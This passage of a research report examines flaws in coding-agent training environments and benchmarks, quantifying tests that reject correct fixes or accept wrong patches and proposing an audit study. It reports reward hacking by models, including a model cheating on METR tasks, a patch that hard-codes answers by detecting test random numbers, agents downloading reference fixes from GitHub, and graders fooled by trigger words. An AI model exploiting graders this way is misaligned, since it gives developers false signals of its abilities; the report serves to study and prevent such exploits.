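| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap is so large partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so scoring a few attempts differently can change the result a lot. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it thinks the model's real abilities are close to those of other leading models.

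METR examined the model's behavior rather than auditing each task for weaknesses, so its result does not measure how often tasks are flawed. METR notes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The test can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat in flawed training environments. OpenAI had to approve METR's post under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR says this did not change its conclusions.

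### Measured flaws in open training sets

Some training sets are public, so researchers can run their tasks. SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and R2E-Gym collect tasks from the history of real projects, much as SWE-bench does. SWE-smith inserts bugs into code and has the agent repair them.

SWE-Gym has had the most careful audit. In 48% of its tasks, at least one of two model families found tests that reject a correct fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports 55% because it counts only the 2,001 tasks whose tests the models judged. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that an agent could not have worked out 33 of 45 flagged requirements from the issue or the code. Of 30 requirements that the models had passed, one researcher objected to only three and the other to only one. The 55% may therefore be somewhat high.

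Tasks that a model never solves are the most likely to be faulty. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts at 77 tasks, and 57 of these (74%) had tests that reject correct fixes. Among the tasks it sometimes solved, 20% had such tests. The auditing models were not shown which tasks Qwen had failed, so its failures can't have influenced their verdicts.

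The researchers also checked 1,854 different passing patches by the small model and counted 484 (26.1%) as wrong. A script showed that each of the 484 had broken something that worked both in the original code and with the reference solution. This method misses incomplete fixes and may count some acceptable patches as wrong. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

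*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. A basic check removed the 15.3% that did not run or whose tests did not fail before the fix and pass after it. A language model then examined the other 17,861 tasks, writing alternative patches and running the tests on them. It judged that the tests disagreed with the issue in 52.5% of these tasks. In 30.0%, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward. The audit kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 only after the model rewrote the issue to state what the tests require.

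*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that had already earned a reward. SWE-smith's makers released the records of 5,016 attempts they had used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared the behaviour of 873 of these patches, all of which differed from the reference solution, with that of the reference solution.

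- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong, in the judgment of a language model that read the issue, both patches and the results.

The share of patches judged wrong depends heavily on the standard, even for the same patches. A second model reviewed the 169 cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 first judged wrong, but also judged 32 others wrong. No person checked any of the cases. Some of the 60 were plainly reward hacks. One patch detected the random numbers that the test used and looked up the right answers in a table it had written.

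The main rates from these audits are:

| Training set | Examined | What was wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,001 tasks | Tests reject a correct fix | 55% |
| SWE-Gym | 1,854 passing patches | Patch breaks existing behaviour | 26.1% |
| R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE | 17,861 tasks | Tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 30.0% |
| Same three sets | 17,861 tasks | Tests too strict or off target | 22.6% |
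| Same three sets | 17,861 tasks | Issue omits something the tests require | 6.9% |
| SWE-smith | 873 rewarded patches | Patch does not fix the issue | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 rewarded patches | Patch does not fix the issue | 5.4% |

The last two rates are shares of rewarded patches, while the 30.0% is a share of tasks, so they aren't comparable. The 26.1% for SWE-Gym is also a share of patches, but a small model generated them, and the researchers counted any damage to existing behaviour, even in cases not mentioned in the issue.

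Rajan also had a language model attack 16 R2E-Gym tasks, and it found between two and four that accept wrong patches. The sample is very small, and a stronger model would probably have found more. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks Rajan found hackable rose from 22.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### What the flaws do in training

The SWE-Gym audit also examined which flaws affect what a model learns. Its training algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, in groups of eight. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied almost a fifth of the groups from which it could learn, while flawed tasks that it never solved supplied under 1%.

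One of these tasks, from the data-analysis library pandas, is to add a warning that a feature is going away. The test passes only if the warning uses the original programmer's exact wording. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that wording passed. Four of the others failed solely because their wording differed. Training on this group therefore rewards the model for guessing or remembering the original wording.

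Buyers who want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3% would reject most tasks that no attempt solves, but would keep tasks like this one. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set did not improve the trained model's average score on two held-out benchmarks. Training on tasks that had survived the audit raised its score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with training on the original tasks. These are averages of three runs with one small model.

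Filtering has also helped with SWE-rebench. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, researchers removed tasks with unclear issues or poor tests from a set of 5,000 and trained a model on successful attempts at the rest. That model outperformed one trained on the unfiltered set by 21.7% on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-rebench V2* instead labels suspect tasks and lets developers decide whether to use them. It suggests that some noisy tasks could be useful late in training, to teach models to cope with fragile environments.

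Researchers disagree about how much it helps to remove false acceptances. The SWE-Gym team added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches and found no clear change in the trained model's scores. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks, and their model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps. When trained with the original tests, it scored no higher than 55.5% in the first 350 steps. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in their comparison, while the SWE-Gym team added tests to only 143 of 512. Liu and colleagues' comparison rests on single runs. SWE-bench Verified's own tests also accept some wrong patches, so neither team's scores show directly whether the model had stopped writing them.

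## How far benchmark flaw frequencies carry over to private training environments

Developers make many private training tasks the way Jimenez and colleagues made SWE-bench, so the same kinds of fault should appear in both. The percentage of faulty tasks is less likely to match, because it also depends on how each developer selects, repairs and discards tasks. A figure from a public audit, such as OpenAI's 30% for SWE-Bench Pro, may therefore be a poor estimate of how many private training tasks are faulty.

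### Shared causes

Training tasks made from pull requests have the same mismatch between issue and tests as SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues point out that whoever writes a pull request's tests already has the fix, so the tests mostly guard against the old bug coming back and rarely have to reject plausible wrong fixes. The same limitation applies when the task is used for training.

Two developers describe the mismatch in their own training tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team mentions instructions that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that require a typo. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers training tasks that agents built from changes in software repositories. The Beam developers concluded that a task can run correctly and still be poor for training, so they added checks that the tests accept equivalent solutions and enforce the requested behaviour.

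Harness-level flaws also recur in training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model that works as an organisation of agents, and the faults its developers found in its 147 training environments, some of which were public. Several of these faults match ones that auditors had found in benchmarks.

| Flaw | Benchmark | Training environment |
|---|---|---|
| The repository's later history contains the fix | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Gym, OpenSWE |
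| The agent can download the fix from GitHub | SWE-Bench Pro | OpenSWE, SWE-rebench V2 |
| The grader reads a result file that the agent can write | FrontierSWE | An environment with a faulty test runner |
| Always doing the same trivial thing earns credit | τ-bench | A task to build a WebAssembly interpreter |

The GitHub flaw had a large effect in both settings. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one leading model copied the reference solution word for word on 351 tasks it had solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. In one of the Avalon audits, 24 of 66 attempts at OpenSWE tasks fetched the fix from GitHub. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

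Flaw rates vary too much among public benchmarks for any one of them to serve as an estimate for private training environments. Rajan used the same kind of attack on four benchmarks released in 2026 and found that 23% of sampled SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks accepted wrong work, compared with 8% of tasks in DeepSWE, 3% in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1.5% in Terminal-Bench-Science.

Private collections also contain a different mixture of tasks. Only 48 of Avalon's 147 environments are for software and IT, and they hold about 4% of its 2.2 million tasks. The developers pick an environment first and then a task within it, so the share of tasks with a flaw would not equal the share of training that the flaw affects.

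### Reasons to expect lower rates

Training produces far more attempts than a typical benchmark run, and there is good evidence that these attempts expose flaws. Avalon's developers examined 10,000 to 100,000 attempts every one to three days. Among other checks, they looked for many attempts with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns credit. In the WebAssembly task, 53 of 225 attempts had the same score as a program that prints "error" for every input. That score was 75% of the best honest result.

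The developers had also audited the environments before training, but they still made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. They found many kinds of flaw in the recorded attempts that they had not found by reading code. If each environment has its own repository, 78% of environments needed at least one fix. That isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of over 10%, because many of Avalon's fixes dealt with crashes and lost sessions. *Avalon-M1* doesn't report how common flaws were after the fixes.

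Some developers and suppliers pay for quality checks, but nobody has published a comparison of flaw rates with and without them. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2. Engineers spent 404 hours on it, or about 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks, and repaired or removed 480. Rajan's 23% figure comes from the repaired version, so paid repair evidently leaves many weak tests in place. It is unclear how much the repairs helped without results from the same attack on the old version.

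Developers can drop tasks from a private training environment more freely than benchmark makers can, because they don't need to keep results comparable with old scores. Beam's developers filtered tasks for quality and difficulty, and Liu and colleagues stop training on a task once the model always solves it or has failed it repeatedly. Discarding tasks surely lowers the overall flaw rate, but it works much better against some flaws than others.

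### Reasons to expect higher rates

*SWE-RM* (2025) notes that automated pipelines produce most software training data, and that nobody has checked the quality of the tests in it. At Auto Benchmark Audit's $0.60 per task, checking Avalon's 2.2 million tasks once would cost about $1.3 million. This makes thorough checks less likely, although a developer could check a sample.

The only evidence that developers build private training environments in haste is one direct report, in which Anthropic admitted that it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Other developers face similar competition, but whether they have the same backlog is conjecture.

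Outsiders found many of the flaws in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but they can't inspect private environments. Some flaws probably survive there for this reason, though nobody has tested this. Public release doesn't guarantee that flaws are removed, since SWE-Gym's tasks still gave away the fix when Avalon's developers used them.

Graders generated by models can fail correct solutions or accept exploits. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (62%) failed on the reference solution. Running the reference solution easily catches those errors. It doesn't catch tests that accept both the reference solution and the exploit, and a model acting as judge sometimes approved such tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), some suites of generated tests added to programming problems removed wrong solutions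 and kept the correct ones, but one included inputs so slow to process that most correct solutions timed out.

A language model that grades answers directly makes different mistakes from a rule-based program. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on 500 maths answers. The program wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. One rejected answer was 0.028672, which the answer key gave as a fraction. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

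*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies of model graders, finds that they usually err on the side of accepting answers. One exception, a specialised maths grader, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. It is unknown how many private environments use model graders or how carefully developers check those graders.

Together, these reasons don't show whether flaw rates are higher or lower in private environments than in public benchmarks. I expect large differences between developers, and between a developer's new environments and those it has trained on for months.

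### What each error does in training

False rejection, where a grader withholds reward from correct work, does the most harm when the grader still accepts a few attempts. The model then learns whatever distinguishes those attempts, which may have nothing to do with quality. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a SWE-Gym task whose test also requires a second feature that the issue doesn't mention. Thirty of 40 attempts did what the issue asked but received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt went beyond the issue.

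When a grader accepts wrong work, training rewards it. Once the model finds a wrong approach that passes, training makes that approach more common, so the grader accepts wrong work more often. By the end of training, the grader's error rate can therefore be far higher than the developer measured beforehand.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this under controlled conditions. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect grader is easy to write, and put different faults into the grader.

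| Fault in the grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final skill |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Skill stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Skill stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Skill collapses to nearly zero |

The model could avoid the rejected format and keep learning. With the grader that accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, so the reward no longer pushed the model to improve. "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while one that learned to mention "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

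The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. One grader that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while a version that accepted them evenly had a higher error rate but only stopped the improvement early.

Ordinary weak tests may do much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python exercises, using either the original tests, about three per exercise, or about a hundred generated ones. After 400 steps, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead on new exercises, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely under the main analysis, which Zhang had fixed in advance.

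The weak tests rewarded some bad code. In the main set of runs, about half of the rewarded solutions that failed the stronger tests were actually wrong. But their share did not grow during training, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes.

These results are consistent if one separates flaws that affect a single task from flaws that one trick can exploit across many. A weak test for one exercise accepts a particular wrong program, which is of no use on other exercises, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum. When Egashira and colleagues tried a false acceptance that the models could hardly exploit, it only slowed learning. A harness-level flaw is more like the "python" case, because one trick can earn rewards on thousands of tasks, so I would worry more about harness flaws than about low-coverage tests. I am inferring this from small models and simple problems,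 and larger models in longer training runs may also learn to look for weak tests.

It is also not established that false acceptance is always worse than false rejection. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that a grader that recognised most correct programs could still give poor training rewards, but cautioned that its results don't show false acceptance to be intrinsically more harmful. In the SWE-Gym experiments, removing or repairing tasks that rejected correct fixes helped, while blocking some false acceptances had no clear effect.

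### Discarding tasks that no attempt passes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training tasks. In 240, the tests reject every attempt. In another 50, the tests accept wrong solutions, and the remaining 710 tasks are sound. The developer runs a model on each task many times and discards every task that no attempt passes. For simplicity, assume the model passes each of the other 760 at least once.

| | Before | After |
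|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 710 | 710 |
| Tasks that nothing can pass | 240 | 0 |
| Tasks that accept wrong work | 50 | 50 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 760 |
| Share with any flaw | 29.0% | 6.6% |
| Share that accept wrong work | 5.0% | 6.6% |

The filter removes the 240 impossible tasks, which are more than four fifths of the flawed tasks, but leaves all 50 exploitable ones, so the exploitable share rises from 5.0% to 6.6%. The impossible tasks never gave the model anything to learn from, so the exploitable tasks were already 6.6% of the tasks that could influence it. The filter saves computing time but doesn't make the remaining rewards more accurate.

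Real filters do worse than this because many unfair tasks can still be solved. In the sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 142 had tests that reject correct fixes. Discarding the 77 tasks that the model had never solved removed 57 of these, or 40%. The researchers replaced the discarded tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved, but some of those were also unfair, leaving 97 unfair tasks in the new set.

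The filter also discards good tasks. Fifteen of the 77 seem to have been sound, and in a separate training run on audited tasks, the model began to solve some it had never solved before. The model had never solved 54% of the tasks in the full SWE-Gym pool, so applying the same rule there would remove over half of them, including many hard tasks the model could have learned from.

Liu and colleagues discard tasks that the model always solves. This might eventually remove a task with a reliable exploit, but by then the model would have received many rewards from it.

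### What audits of failed tasks leave out

An audit of only the failed tasks in the invented collection would find most of the 240 impossible ones and few of the 50 that accept wrong work, and it might report a flaw rate of 24%. The developer's filter would remove all the flaws the audit had found, and nearly all the remaining flaws would be of a kind the audit had not looked for.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 faulty tasks, 16.4% of the benchmark. It covered only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so that figure is a poor guide to the share of faulty tasks that would remain after a developer discarded the tasks that no attempt passes. Some of the 82 would probably remain, since o3 may have solved them occasionally.

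Audits of passing attempts are more relevant to a filtered collection, though the rates from these audits range from 5% to 50% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the method. In SWE-Gym, 19% to 36% of passing patches were wrong at every difficulty level, so a developer can't avoid wrong patches by choosing tasks with a particular pass rate.

### A study that would settle the question

The most useful study would give outside reviewers a random sample of the environments that several developers train on. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample, both from all the environments the developer built or bought and from those it used in training. Comparing the two would show how many flaws the developer's own checks remove. The reviewers should also know how many attempts the model made at each task, so that they could report the flawed shares of environments, tasks and training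 separately.

A published rubric would have to cover both tasks that reject correct solutions and tasks that accept incorrect ones. *SWE-rebench V2* is a starting point. It has codes for faults such as function names that the issue never gives, essential information behind a link, and tests that depend on unrelated changes, but no code for tests that check too little. The eight flaw classes from the BenchJack audit by Wang and colleagues would cover much of what is missing, especially faults in the harness.

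Each verdict should come with a solution that another person can run. A false rejection needs a correct solution that the grader fails, and a false acceptance needs a wrong one that it passes. A person would still have to judge whether the solution is correct, and could answer "cannot tell". The study would also have to name the models that searched for exploits and repeat the search, because Rajan found that a newer model more than doubled the exploit rate on the same tasks.

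OpenAI's July audit, which had five engineers review each task, is a good model, except that the reviewers should see a random sample of tasks and not only flagged ones. They should also review some SWE-Bench Pro tasks under the same rules to allow a direct comparison of private and public flaw rates, although some engineers might recognise the public tasks.

With 300 tasks from one developer, the study could estimate a true rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. The margin would be wider if tasks from the same environment shared faults, so the sample should cover as many environments as possible. Reviewing each task five times would mean 1,500 reviews, about as many as OpenAI's engineers did in July. At the pace of OpenAI's 2024 campaign, the reviews would take roughly 670 hours, plus the time to write and run the test solutions.

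Access is the harder problem. Developers treat their environments as trade secrets, so reviewers would probably have to work on the developers' own computers and publish only rates and general descriptions. Those could still be informative if developers agreed in advance to publication whatever the result. Otherwise, developers could withhold bad results, making the published rates look better than the real ones.
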